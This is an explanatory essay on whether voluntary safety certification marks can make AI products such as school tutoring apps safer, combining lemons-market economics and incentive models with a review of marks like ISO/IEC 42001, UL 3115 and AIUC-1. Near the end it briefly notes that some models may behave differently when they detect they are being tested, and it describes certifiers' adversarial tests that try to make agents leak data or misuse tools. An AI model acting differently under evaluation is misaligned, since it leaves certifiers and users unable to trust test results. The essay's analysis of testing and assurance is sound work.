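# Can voluntary safety certification marks work for AI products?

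## What a voluntary safety mark is and what problem it addresses

A voluntary safety certification mark is a label that a company may display after an outside certifier finds that its product or organisation meets a stated standard. Companies are not legally required to seek the mark and can sell products without it. Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient products, works this way. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a voluntary programme that relies on independent certifiers.

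Makers of AI products can now apply for marks too. Digital Promise, a US education nonprofit, offers a badge for AI tools in schools, described in *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* (2025). Governments are encouraging the market for outside checks. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the number of companies in the country's AI assurance market at more than 524. California's governor has signed a bill, sponsored by Sen. Jerry McNerney, that sets up a voluntary framework for independent AI verifiers (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026).

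### What the buyer cannot see

A school choosing an AI tutoring app can compare prices before it buys, and after a term it will know whether pupils like the app and whether its explanations are clear. Safety is harder to judge, because the school would have to know whether the content filter still works forty messages into a conversation, where the pupils' data go, and whether a child who relies on the app for two years loses the habit of starting a problem alone. A first year without a serious incident is weak evidence of safety, since serious failures may be rare, and the school cannot detect a slow harm to learning without comparing its pupils with similar pupils who did not use the app. Economists use the term "credence good" for something that buyers struggle to judge even after using it.

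Schools seem to take the safety of education products on trust. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms in 2025 and 2026, told the UK Parliament that safety in this market is "assumed, but not demonstrated". The institute has some stake in that conclusion because it runs audits, but a press release from the London School of Economics (LSE) also supports it, stating that England has no public list of approved education products that meet expected safety standards.

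*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality can stop a market from working. Its example is second-hand cars, where the owner knows whether the car is a bad one (a "lemon") and the buyer does not. In a simple case, each car has a quality *x* between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. The owner values the car at *x* and the buyer would value it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot see *x*, so all cars sell at one price, *p*, and only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*. This is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody trades. At a price of 1, for example, the average car on offer is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car is then worth about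 0.56.

Markets for AI products have not vanished, and Akerlof's extreme result depends on the numbers he chose. But his point about the reward for quality still applies. When buyers judge products by average quality, the returns from one seller's good product "accrue mainly to the entire group", and the seller who paid for it gets only a small share.

Invented figures for tutoring apps show how this could work. Suppose a safe app costs £12 per pupil to supply and an unsafe one £8, and schools would pay £15 for an app they knew to be safe and £9 for one they knew to be unsafe. If half the apps are safe and schools cannot tell which, they will pay the average, £12. A safe app then breaks even, while an unsafe one makes £4 per pupil. If some makers of safe apps quit or cut back on testing, and only a third of the apps are safe, the average falls to £11 and safe apps lose money. Schools would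 have paid enough to cover the cost of safety, but they could not tell which apps to pay it for.

Akerlof's model fits AI imperfectly because his car owner knows what the car is like, whereas an AI developer may not know how its app will respond to a conversation that nobody has tried. If seller and buyer are equally ignorant, Akerlof's market does not collapse, because good and bad cars sell together at a price that reflects the average. But the developer still has only weak reasons to pay to find out how safe its app is.

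Akerlof also listed institutions that counter the problem, including guarantees and brand names. Both work best when the buyer eventually notices that the product was bad and can then claim on the guarantee or avoid the brand. When the buyer may never trace a harm to the product, someone else has to check for it. Akerlof's example of an outside body that vouches for quality was the school system, which certifies workers' abilities to employers. He added that the certifying body "must be credible", and that when employers distrust a school, its able students lose too.

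### From application to withdrawal

If a company seeks a mark for an app that tutors 11- to 14-year-olds in mathematics, the company is the applicant and the school is the buyer. There are four other roles: the writer of the standard, the certifier, the accreditation body and the scheme owner. The accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and independent. The scheme owner sets the rules that connect the parties, such as which tests count and how often to repeat them. One organisation can fill several of these roles. Digital Promise, for example, drew up its requirements with 39 school district leaders, technologists, school staff and AI researchers, and its own experts assess the applications. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) only writes standards, and its *Conformity assessment* directs companies to an external body for certification.

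The standard comes first, since it limits what the mark can mean. Suppose that a scheme owner adopts *Generative AI: product safety standards*, which England's Department for Education wrote as guidance for suppliers and schools and which would suit this app. Under these standards, filtering must work throughout a conversation and catch misspellings and other languages. The app must alert staff when a pupil discloses something that may be a safeguarding issue. It should start with hints and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. A tester can check all of these by using the app. Suppliers should also make "every effort" to limit long-term developmental harm, but a tester would struggle to decide what counts as a pass. Carnahan and Phelps warn that standards can miss what matters. In their example, a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord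 gives no assurance about the heating element.

The company applies, hands over its documents and gives the certifier access to a particular version of the app. A laboratory might then run several thousand scripted conversations in which simulated pupils ask for banned material or demand the answer outright. For requirements about conduct, such as keeping records of complaints, an auditor reads files and interviews staff. Carnahan and Phelps separate this gathering of evidence from the decision, in which the certifier reviews the evidence and either attests that the product meets the requirements or refuses. Suppose the app fails at first because it gives the full solution to a pupil who types "just tell me" three times. The company fixes the fault, the laboratory repeats the test, and the certifier grants the mark. The company then puts the mark on its website and in its bids for school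 contracts.

Six months later the company swaps in a newer language model. The label is still on the website, but the tests were of the old version. Surveillance, meaning checks made after the mark is granted, is meant to deal with such changes. The certifier can obtain the app as schools receive it, rather than a copy the company has prepared, and repeat some or all of the tests. The ISO standard on third-party marks treats surveillance as part of any scheme behind a mark, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh's *ISO/CASCO*, but Carnahan and Phelps note that some certification programmes leave it optional. The standard can also change. The Department for Education first published its list on 22 January 2025 and a year later added requirements, including some on cognitive development, so a mark granted in between would have covered fewer requirements.

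If the new version gives away answers again, the certifier can demand a correction. If the company doesn't make one, the certifier withdraws the mark and the company must remove the label. Schools that bought the app because of the label will learn of the withdrawal only if someone tells them or they check a register of current certificates.

The accreditation body assesses the certifier against international requirements for competence and impartiality. Because the chain of checkers has to end somewhere, the accreditation body itself declares that it meets the requirements for accreditation bodies, though other accreditation bodies may review its work.

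### Labels that resemble a voluntary mark

The company could have skipped all this and announced that its app met the department's standards. Such a statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. The supplier may have paid an independent laboratory for the tests behind it, but the supplier decides whether the evidence is good enough. Carnahan and Phelps consider declarations suitable where a failure would do little damage, or where the declarations are backed by penalties and recalls. A tutoring app for children may not meet the first condition.

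Unlike a voluntary mark, the European Union's CE marking is required by law. *Article 48* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to affix the marking to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced by Media & Learning (2026), includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in schools, even when those outcomes are used to steer learning. A tutoring app that scores pupils and uses the scores to pick their next lesson could well be covered. These rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

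A compulsory mark is not necessarily stricter than a voluntary one, and for education it may involve no outside check. The European Commission's *Article 43* still displays the wording that preceded the 2026 amendments. Under that wording, providers of high-risk education systems assess themselves through "internal control", without an outside assessment body. CE marking on the tutoring app would therefore rest on the company's own assessment, backed by legal liability. It would also do little to help a school choose, because every competing app in the same class would need the marking too.

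Reviewers can also rate a product without waiting for the company to apply. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments* offers 22 independent reviews of AI systems that children and teenagers use, and scores each against the same eight principles. This approach can cover products whose makers would never volunteer. A voluntary mark leaves those products unlabelled, and a missing label is hard to interpret because the product may have failed, or its maker may be small and short of money or may not have heard of the scheme. However, outside reviewers may see less of the product, since a company that has not agreed to an assessment has no reason to show them its records or unreleased versions.

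Voluntary marks can certify either a product or a company's management system. Product certification means that a particular product passed tests or inspection. UL 3115, from the US safety-testing company UL Solutions, is an AI example. Management-system certification means that a company follows stated procedures, as with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The tutoring company could earn a management-system certificate by showing that it assigns responsibility for risks, documents its decisions and responds when problems emerge. The auditor would not have tested whether the app gives away answers, although good procedures may well lead to a better app. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in 2026, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which do not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody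 can misuse Claude.

### Sorting and improvement

Suppose the mark is sound and marked products are safer than the rest. This can happen in two ways. Under the sorting effect, the mark goes to products that were already safer and leaves their safety unchanged. Under the improvement effect, companies make products safer in order to get or keep the mark. In the story above, the repair after the first failed test was an example of improvement if the company would not have made it anyway.

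Another invented example shows why the difference matters. Ten tutoring apps have 1,000 pupils each. Four are safe, with one serious incident each per year, and six are unsafe, with five each, for a total of 34 incidents a year. A certifier with a perfect test then marks the four safe apps.

| What happens next | Incidents a year | Rate per 1,000 pupils, marked and unmarked apps |
|---|---|---|
| No company changes its app and no school switches | 34 | 1 and 5 |
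| No company changes its app, but half the pupils on unmarked apps move to marked ones | 22 | 1 and 5 |
| Two unsafe apps become safe and earn the mark, and no school switches | 26 | 1 and 5 |

Sorting produced a larger benefit in the second row than improvement did in the third. Buyers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones are better off, even if the products stay the same. The same is true in Akerlof's model, where the quality of each car is fixed. If buyers and sellers have the same information and buyers have enough money, all the cars sell, for a gain of half a unit of value per car.

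But sorting helps only those who switch, and they can do no better than the safest product already on sale. If all ten apps had been unsafe, even a perfect test would have marked none of them. A pupil whose school keeps the same app benefits only if that app becomes safer. This limit matters more in a young field like AI, where it is far from clear that every product category contains a safe option.

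The last column of the table shows that marked apps have a fifth of the incident rate of unmarked ones in every row, including the row where the mark achieved nothing. So a certifier that reports fewer accidents among its certified companies hasn't shown that certification prevented any. To measure the improvement effect, a researcher has to follow the same products or companies before and after certification and compare them with similar ones that did not seek the mark.

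Sponsors of marks usually hope for both effects. Digital Promise writes that its badge lets well-designed products "signal that they meet the standards", and that it considered how it could "push the market to improve" when choosing the requirements. The announcement names school districts that plan to use the badge in purchasing, but gives no figures on whether any applicant changed its product. Outside assessment does not bring change by itself, even when the law requires it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers did.

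A voluntary mark does more than signal existing safety if some company makes its product safer than it would have been without the mark.

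## When a mark gives companies a reason to make products safer

The earliest economic argument for voluntary certification applies even if no company improves its product. In Akerlof's market, the owner of a good car withdraws it because buyers will pay only for an average one. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered a market where the owner can have the car's quality certified instead. The sellers with the best products certify first. This lowers the average quality of the uncertified products, so the next-best sellers now lose by selling at the average price and certify too, a process that Viscusi says "unravels from the top down".

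Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the logic with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many it holds and cannot lie about the number, but he can be vague. If he says the box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that it is empty. So he does best to give the true number, even if he has no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but cannot falsify it. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything.

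If this held for AI tutoring apps, all but the worst would carry proof of their safety, and a school could avoid any app without it. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result, and several look doubtful here. Sellers must know their own quality, but an AI developer may not have run the tests. Quality must lie on a single scale, but an app can filter content well and protect personal data poorly. Buyers must also assume that a product without proof is among the worst. Dranove and Jin suggest that hospital patients may not assume this, because they still believe their own hospital is above average. The result also requires that sellers can prove their quality at no cost.

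### What a fee does

A simple case shows how a fee affects which products get certified. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A certificate costs *c* and shows a product's exact quality. Let *t* be the quality at which a seller earns the same with or without a certificate. Sellers below *t* don't certify, so buyers value an uncertified product at that group's average quality, *t*/2. A seller at *t* would get *t* − *c* with a certificate and *t*/2 without one. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so only sellers with quality above 2*c* certify.

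If the fee is 0.1, for example, sellers certify products above 0.2, and the rest sell for 0.1. If the fee is zero, sellers certify everything above the very bottom, as in Grossman's example. If the fee is above 0.5, nobody certifies, because even a perfect product would earn less than 0.5 after the fee, and it would sell for 0.5 if no seller certified. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (Long, 2023) gives the same derivation and then lets the certifier choose its fee. The certifier earns *c*(1 − 2*c*), which is highest at a fee of 0.25, so a profit-maximizing certifier would leave half the market uncertified.

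Whether the fee is too high depends on the value of the product. A $20,000 assessment is a small expense for an app sold to thousands of schools but prohibitive for one sold to ten.

*Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* finds that a market can still separate fully by quality when the certification test makes errors, if the model includes buyers' decision whether to buy. According to the paper, De and Nabar argued in 1991 that an imperfect test prevents full separation.

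But whether the test is perfect or not, each product in these models has a fixed quality, so certification can only sort.

### When improving the product pays

Suppose a company has an unsafe product and could make it safe at a cost of *k*. The certifier charges a fee, *f*, whether or not the product passes. A safe product passes with probability α (the true pass rate) and an unsafe one with probability β (the false pass rate). The premium, *P*, is the extra profit a product earns by carrying the mark. It may come from higher prices, more customers, or access that uncertified products lack. For instance, *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a regime in which certified AI agents get protected access to a user's online accounts, while platforms may shut out uncertified agents.

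The company has three sensible options. If it improves the product and applies, it can expect α*P* − *f* − *k*. If it applies with the product as it is, it can expect β*P* − *f*. If it does neither, it gets nothing. Improving therefore has to pass two tests:

- It must beat applying with the unsafe product, which requires (α − β)*P* ≥ *k*.
- It must beat staying out, which requires α*P* − *f* − *k* ≥ 0.

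If improving doesn't pay, the company still applies with the unsafe product whenever β*P* ≥ *f*.

In this example, the premium is $100,000, the fee is $20,000, improving the product costs $50,000, and the test passes 95% of safe products. The table shows the company's expected profit as the test gets worse at catching unsafe ones.

| False pass rate (β) | Improve and apply | Apply without improving | What the company does |
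|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $25,000 | −$10,000 | Improves |
| 0.30 | $25,000 | $10,000 | Improves |
| 0.45 | $25,000 | $25,000 | Either |
| 0.50 | $25,000 | $30,000 | Buys the mark and improves nothing |

At a false pass rate of 0.50, a safe product is still almost twice as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so the mark carries some information. But it doesn't justify spending $50,000 to make a product safer, because the improvement raises the chance of passing by 45 percentage points, and 45% of the premium is only $45,000.

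*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents a labour-market model with much the same structure. Workers decide whether to acquire a skill that employers can observe only through a noisy signal, such as a test or an interview. A worker acquires the skill if it raises the chance of getting the better job by enough to make it worthwhile. When employers lower the standard for a group, its members may have less reason to acquire the skill, because they can expect to get the better job without it.

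The fee does not affect whether an applicant improves its product, because the applicant pays it either way. Even if the assessment were free, with β at 0.50 the company would net $45,000 by improving and $50,000 by not improving. A higher fee would discourage companies with unsafe products from applying, but it would not make those products safer. A scheme owner who wants improvement has to widen the gap between the two pass rates or raise the premium, which would have to exceed about $111,000 at the same β.

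Making the test harder helps only up to a point. Suppose a very strict test passes 2% of unsafe products but only 60% of safe ones. Making its product safer would then raise a company's expected premium by $58,000, which is more than the improvement costs. But the company would pay $70,000 in total for a 60% chance of a $100,000 premium, so it wouldn't seek the mark.

A second attempt lets a company that fails fix its product and pass, as the tutoring company described earlier did, but it can also weaken the reason to fix the product before the first test. Suppose every applicant gets a free second attempt and β is 0.30. A company does best to submit the unsafe product first and spend the $50,000 on improving it only if it fails. This yields $41,500 on average, against $29,750 for improving before the first attempt. Three in ten such companies would then get the mark without fixing anything,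 whereas with a single attempt they would all have improved first. AI products may be especially exposed to this problem because the same model can give different answers to the same question, so a second test may go better by luck.

Models of certification usually include applicants with unsafe products. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, assume that good products always pass and that every applicant bears a fixed cost. A seller of a bad product applies only if the chance of passing and selling alongside good products justifies that cost, so a sufficiently accurate test deters it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which discusses certificates for AI agents, cites the website privacy seal TRUSTe as a warning that certifiers can fail to do their job.

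### Where the premium comes from

The premium, treated as fixed so far, depends on what buyers believe about the mark and how many of them notice it. If buyers find out that many marked products are unsafe, they should stop paying extra.

Suppose there are 100 apps, of which 20 are safe, and all of them apply to the certifier with the false pass rate of 0.50. The mark goes to 19 safe apps and 40 unsafe ones, so a marked app has a 32% chance of being safe and an unmarked one about 2%. If buyers would pay a $100,000 premium when they take the mark as proof of safety and its absence as proof of danger, a premium proportional to the real difference of 30 percentage points would be about $30,000. The maker of an unsafe app can then expect only $15,000 from applying, which is less than the fee, so some of these makers drop out. As they leave, the mark becomes more informative and the premium rises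 until it settles at $40,000, where an unsafe applicant just breaks even.

The buyers in this example have learned everything about the mark, and they have driven away some of the unsafe applicants, but no app has become safer. With a premium of $40,000, a company would gain $18,000 by making its app safer, which still costs $50,000. If anything, well-informed buyers have made improvement less attractive, and only a better test would change that.

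Low expectations can also be self-fulfilling. In Coate and Loury's model, employers who expect a group to be unskilled rarely give its members the better job, so few members invest in skills and the employers turn out to be right. Something similar could happen to a new safety mark. If schools assume it means little, it earns almost no premium, and hardly any company improves its product to get it.

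Bai (2024), in *Melons as Lemons*, studied this kind of trap in an experiment with 60 watermelon sellers in 60 markets in Shijiazhuang, China. Sellers were better than customers at picking out sweet melons, and households said they would pay 28% more on average for a premium pile, but sellers offered one mixed pile at one price. Bai randomly assigned sellers in 40 of the markets either a cheap sticker or a more expensive laser-cut label. Customers saw the laser label as a costly and credible sign of quality. Over eight weeks, sellers with the laser label offered sweeter melons and earned 30–40% more profit from sales, while the sticker group did no better than sellers with no label. Bai also temporarily paid some sellers to provide higher quality, and only those with laser labels continued to do so after the payments stopped. The next season, without the laser label, every market went back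 to mixed piles.

This is good evidence that a label can change what sellers do, because Bai assigned the labels at random. But no outside certifier checked the melons. The sellers, who didn't grow the melons, could also raise quality by sorting their stock, which is much easier than redesigning an AI product. And customers could learn about quality unusually easily, by tasting a melon soon after buying it. Even so, Bai estimates that customers were so pessimistic about the stickers that a seller would have needed a long time to build a reputation.

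Buyers can learn far less about a product's safety by using it. Suppose an unsafe app causes five serious incidents a year per 100,000 pupils and a safe one causes one. A school with 1,000 pupils would have a 95% chance of an incident-free year with the unsafe app and a 99% chance with the safe one. It would have to use the unsafe app for about 14 years before it was more likely than not to have had an incident. *Certification of Socially Responsible Behavior*, a paper on eco-labels and fair-trade coffee, argues that buyers who cannot judge a product by using it cannot judge the certificate's accuracy either. Someone who pooled incident reports from hundreds of schools could judge safety much better, if the schools reported incidents and knew which app was involved.

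Delays in detecting harm make it even harder for buyers to learn whether a mark is accurate. For cases where sellers can't prove quality, Grossman's remedy was a warranty against something the buyer can see, such as a car breaking down. A gradual harm to users' learning involves no such visible event, and the company may have replaced the model several times before anyone measures the harm. Until then, an inaccurate mark can keep its premium, and a new, accurate mark may have to wait years for the evidence that would earn it one.

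Even an accurate mark may earn only a small premium from buyers if the harm it covers falls on other people. An AI agent that reads and answers a user's messages also handles what other people wrote, and *Delegation Rights* points out that those people never chose to use it. If the agent leaks their messages, they may not find out which product was responsible, and they were not its customers. The user might know that the agent is careless with other people's secrets and still buy it.

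### What the calculation leaves out

The example has one company with one improvement cost, but real companies' costs differ. If costs were spread evenly from zero to $100,000, 65% of companies would improve with a false pass rate of 0.30 and 45% with a rate of 0.50. A slightly worse test would then stop only some companies from improving. Differing costs also help sustain the premium. If every company improved, an unmarked app would be a safe app that had failed the test by chance, and a buyer who knew this would pay nothing extra for the mark.

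Companies also have reasons other than a mark to make products safe. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises a well-known model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect their future profits. This works only if buyers eventually learn about quality. Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordoñez (2011), in *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns*, found that some new firms make a costly investment in quality if buyers can learn about it, but none do if buyers never learn.

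Reputation and legal liability can be combined into *L*, the amount a company expects to save in lost customers and damages by making its product safe. Without a mark, the company improves its product if *L* is at least *k*. With a mark that is worth applying for, it does so if *L* + (α − β)*P* is at least *k*. Even the lax test, with its false pass rate of 0.50, can change the decision. If *L* is $10,000, the total benefit of improving is $55,000, so the company spends the $50,000. If *L* is $60,000, the company would have improved anyway, and the mark only helps buyers tell safe products from unsafe ones. A mark can therefore change the behaviour of companies whose other reasons to improve fall somewhat short of the cost. There may be many such companies in AI, since harms that buyers can't trace are also hard to take to court.

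The applicant may not be the company best placed to fix the fault, either. Many AI apps run on another firm's language model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which several competing firms use one provider's language model and bear the cost of accidents. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Tsoy leaves out certification and catastrophic risks, but a mark on a tutoring app would probably have the same problem, because the premium goes to the app's maker and the provider benefits only if it can charge more for its model.

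Finally, a company might spend money on passing the test instead of on safety. Dranove and Jin describe hospitals that avoided the sickest patients when report cards tracked their results. In the example with a false pass rate of 0.30, suppose spending $10,000 to tune an unsafe product to the certifier's questions would double its chance of passing to 0.60. The company could then expect $30,000 from tuning and $25,000 from making the product safe. A certifier can make tuning less profitable by keeping its questions secret or changing them often.

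## What the AI marks on offer test and how long a result holds

AI companies can already choose among several marks. Some certifiers review a company's documents without trying the product, while others examine the product itself, and one scheme requires new tests every three months. These differences determine the true and false pass rates, α and β, and therefore how much reason a company has to fix an unsafe product before it applies.

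### From paperwork to attacks on a running product

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, is among the marks that rely most on paperwork. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the holders include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, according to CEPA. When UL Solutions audits a company against this standard, the evidence can include governance policies, risk assessments and records of how the company developed and checked its models, according to UL's *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026).

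Since 2025, a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what certifiers must do. CEPA reports that in January 2026 the British Standards Institution became the first certifier accredited under the UK Accreditation Service's ISO/IEC 42001 scheme. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026), which requires a certifier to assess threats to its own impartiality, which can include its finances, its marketing and commissions for referring clients. Such accreditation should make audits more consistent.

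Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* applies to a product, but reviewers check how the company manages risk, governs data, keeps records and provides for human oversight. They don't test the AI model, and the company supplies its own test procedures and results for accuracy and robustness. The requirements are stricter for riskier products. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark in Practice*, a summary of a November 2025 webinar, gives a chatbot that explains university admission criteria as a lower-risk example and a surveillance camera with several AI functions as a higher-risk one. Nemko advertises "independent verification" that AI systems meet the highest standards of safety, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the mark includes no tests of bias or accuracy.

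AIQA Global's newer product seal, announced in November in *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026), may also mostly assess governance. AIQA already scores whole companies from 0 to 200, using 250 data points on matters such as oversight, technical robustness and staff education. In *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026), one of AIQA's founders says the score grades how ready a firm is "to adopt AI as it changes". If the seal uses a similar method, a high result would be evidence that the company is organised, but only indirect evidence that its product is safe.

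The German testing company TÜV SÜD writes a separate test programme for each application of its mark for low-risk AI. The programmes cover energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety. The mark's first uses are automatic sliding doors and driverless transport vehicles in warehouses. UL 3115 is much broader. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* describes it as a way to evaluate whether a specific product is safe for its intended use, but many of UL 3115's principles concern conduct, such as documentation, accountability and oversight.

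AIUC-1 involves the most testing of a live product. It covers AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds or changing files. The mark comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that also sells insurance for agents. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes an assessment that takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps to close them. It then tries to make the agent invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. An auditor reviews the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sensiba, another audit firm, writes that the auditor must also review production code and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. The number evidently varies, since KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests of its certified agent, aIQ Capture.

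The certificates last one to three years. The AIUC-1 terms in the table come from *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which holds the mark.

| Mark | What it certifies | Main evidence | Valid for | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (UL's terms) | A company's system for managing AI | Policies, risk assessments, development records | Typically 3 years | Yearly audit |
| Nemko AI Trust Mark | The development process behind a product | Documents, including the company's own test results | 2 years | Yearly audit |
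| UL 3115 | A product | Documents, code review, demonstrations | 3 years | Yearly audit, mainly of procedures |
| AIUC-1 | An agent chosen by the applicant | Documents, code, logs, adversarial tests | 1 year | Tests at least every 3 months |

Names of certified companies are easier to find than a total. KPMG lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among holders of AIUC-1, and CPA Practice Advisor (2026) adds Fieldguide and BlackLine, but neither gives a count. Since June, companies in the public STAR registry of cloud and AI services have been able to add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which runs the registry. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

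Among governments, Singapore's favours voluntary governance and testing, CEPA notes. IEEE, TrustArc and HITRUST offer certifications too.

### A UL 3115 certificate from application to withdrawal

According to the launch announcement in I-Connect007, UL 3115 is an "Outline of Investigation", UL's term for criteria it writes for new technologies that have no established UL standard. If the company behind the mathematics tutoring app applied to UL, UL alone would decide which requirements apply, under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026). If no criteria fit the app, UL could write some.

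The company hands over design documents, development procedures and other data. It may also have to show reviewers its code, demonstrate the app and let UL's staff visit its offices. It must tell its subcontractors to cooperate. If the app runs on another firm's language model, that firm may hold much of the useful evidence, and a small app maker has little power to get it.

If the app meets the requirements, UL issues a certificate and an assessment report. The company still needs UL's written permission to display the UL Mark. It may then mention UL in its advertising, but it may not imply that UL endorses the app or guarantees any aspect of it. A school that takes the mark as a promise of safety therefore assumes more than the company is allowed to claim.

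UL schedules surveillance once a year, for a separate fee, to confirm that the company has "adequate processes and procedures" for continuing to meet the requirements. UL can ask for the same kinds of evidence as the first time, including a new demonstration, but the terms don't require it to repeat any test.

For the rest of the year, UL relies largely on what the company reports. The company must notify UL whenever it changes the app, and UL decides whether the change requires another assessment. The company must also tell UL if the app no longer meets the requirements or could be a substantial hazard to users, and it must keep a record of complaints for UL to inspect.

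Suppose the company swaps in a newer language model after six months, as in the earlier example. If it notifies UL, UL may accept the change or ask for a further assessment at the company's expense. If it doesn't, the certificate is no longer valid under the terms, but the label may stay on the website until UL finds out.

UL withdraws the certificate if the company modifies the app without notice, fails a surveillance audit, misuses the mark or otherwise breaks the agreement. UL may then visit the company's premises to check that it has stopped using the mark.

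### How unsafe products pass and safe ones fail

Pupils can type anything into a tutoring app, so a certifier can test only a small sample of what they might type, whereas a laboratory can test most of the few things a sliding door does.

Suppose a safe app gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000 and an unsafe app in one out of 1,000. A certifier holds 900 realistic conversations with each, close to the number of tests that KPMG reports, and refuses the mark after a single harmful answer. The safe app passes with probability 0.9999⁹⁰⁰, or 91%, and the unsafe app with probability 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or 41%. In the earlier example, where the premium was $100,000 and the improvement cost $50,000, making the app safe would raise the expected premium by about $51,000, barely enough to justify the improvement.

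A longer test helps, but only if the certifier also changes its rule for passing.

| Conversations | Harmful answers allowed | Safe app passes (α) | Unsafe app passes (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | 91% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 98% | 1% |

If the certifier tests each app with 10,000 conversations and fails it for a single harmful answer, it turns away most of the safe apps, and their makers would stop applying. If it allows three harmful answers, most safe apps pass and hardly any unsafe ones do. Software can hold 10,000 conversations cheaply, although someone has to make sure that it recognises harmful answers. A certifier can therefore largely solve the problem of chance sampling errors by spending more on testing.

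Differences between the test and real use are harder to fix. The calculation holds only if the certifier's conversations resemble those of pupils. If the app's filter tends to fail forty messages into a conversation and the certifier stops after five, the test will miss the fault whether it includes 900 conversations or 10,000. Certifiers also write attacks, which uncover known weaknesses faster than ordinary conversations do, but a school can't infer from the failure rate under attack how often its own pupils will see a harmful answer. Some models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

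A fault can also lie outside what the applicant asked the certifier to examine. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which agent, tools and data flows to include. KPMG's certificate, for instance, covers only aIQ Capture, not other AI tools the firm may use. Desai (2026), the head of Schellman, describes a similar weakness in AI audits in general, which her firm sells. In *Schellman CEO*, she warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement.

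An app with a fault outside the test's scope passes as often as it would if the company had fixed the fault. In the earlier model, α and β are equal for that fault, so (α − β)*P* is zero and even a very large premium gives the company no reason to fix it. Suppose that 40% of unsafe apps are unsafe only in ways that the certifier doesn't examine, and that the test misses one in ten of the others. The overall false pass rate is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 46%, even though the rate within the test's scope is only 10%.

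Sometimes a mark covers a risk without requiring a test for it. The version of AIUC-1 attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to an international body of financial regulators, requires outside tests for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised actions. For cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, the company need only "implement or document" guardrails. A description of a guardrail is much weaker evidence than a failed attempt to get past it. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the evidence in the standard's safety and society categories, because paperwork alone can satisfy some of those requirements.

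The tutoring app has a similar problem. AIUC-1 requires outside tests for additional high-risk outputs that the company has listed in its own risk catalogue, so the tests would cover slow harm to learning only if the company had listed it. Even then, an assessment of four to eight weeks would be too short to measure that harm.

When the certifier examines only documents, β depends on how closely good paperwork correlates with product safety. Good procedures probably make products safer, but a large company can assign staff to produce the documents for an unsafe product. A small company with a safe product may fail because nobody wrote down how it tests its updates, which lowers α and keeps out the kind of applicant a scheme owner would want to attract.

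### The product changes and the certificate stays

These pass rates apply to the version the certifier examined. Under UL's terms for ISO/IEC 42001, a result applies "only at the point in time and scope assessed". This limit may not matter much for a company's management procedures, which can stay the same while the models change. It matters more for a certificate based on tests of an app's answers.

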